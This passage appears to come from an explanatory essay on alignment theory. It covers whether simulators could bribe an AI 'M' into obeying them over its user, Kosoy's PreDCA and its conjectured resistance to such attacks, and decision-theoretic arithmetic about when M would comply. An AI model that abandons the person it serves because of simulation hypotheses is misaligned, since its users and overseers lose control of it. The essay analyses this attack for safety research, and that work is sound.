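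The critic asked whether a simulator could slow the real user's responses and speed up its own, so that only the simulator met the limit. Kosoy replied that M will reject a simulation that doesn't match everything M observes. The simulation therefore has to compute how the user and M respond to each other, and cannot loosen that connection. The critic suggested tiny delays in places M had not yet examined closely, such as parts of the user's brain. Kosoy thought the user would still be within the limit. She was more concerned about a simulation that modelled the user so crudely that M did not recognise an agent there, because M might then take the simulator for its user. She suggested letting crudely modelled agents count as possible users, but said the details probably required more mathematics.

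The critic also argued that no procedure could exclude every attack, because so many are possible. Kosoy compared the problem to cryptography, where some protocols resist all attacks as long as their assumptions hold. She hopes to prove something similar for PreDCA. The proof might include a theorem that an AI and a user who observe each other closely will reach compatible beliefs. M could then accept a simulation hypothesis only if the user should accept it too, and in that case M would still be serving the right person. At the time of the exchange she had not proved this theorem, so PreDCA's resistance to simulators was a conjecture supported by informal arguments.

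PreDCA would not help an M with the goal of the Universal Alignment Test, because that M's utility depends only on the cases in which it is simulated. If it discarded those cases, every action would have the same expected utility.

### Which direction is easier

Here the simulators commit themselves and M yields, as H yields to M's commitment in the argument about indirect normativity. The simulators' task is in some ways easier than M's. M has to work out H's verdict without running H, but a simulator runs M in full and can check whether M complied before deciding whether to deliver the bribe.

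Even a causal M would accept the bribe, because if it is in the simulation, its compliance *causes* the simulator to pay. The fixed-output calculation, which would protect H from M, therefore does not protect M's makers from a simulator. The simulator needs a commitment or an updateless decision theory in order to pay. Once the simulated M has complied, paying cannot cause anything in the unsimulated worlds, so a causal simulator would keep its universe.

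M knows much less about the simulators than H knows about M. M has to consider endless possible simulators, much like someone worrying about Roko's basilisk. The simulators may also struggle to pick out M's world from many similar ones. In the dispute over whether simulators could save humanity, one participant argued that the amount distant civilisations could offer for a particular world falls exponentially with the information they lack about which world it is. If they lacked ten bits, for example, they would have 1,024 equally likely candidates.

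Under the Universal Alignment Test, M may act on even a poor guess about the simulators, because it has nothing else to care about. It only has to judge which demand carries the most weight. An M that served V would need a stronger reason to obey. If it put the chance that it was simulated at 1%, expected 0.8 from serving V in the real world, and could gain at most 1 by obeying a simulator, obeying would be worth at most 0.01 and serving V at least 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792. A simulator would first have to convince M that it was probably in a simulation, for instance by running very many copies of it.
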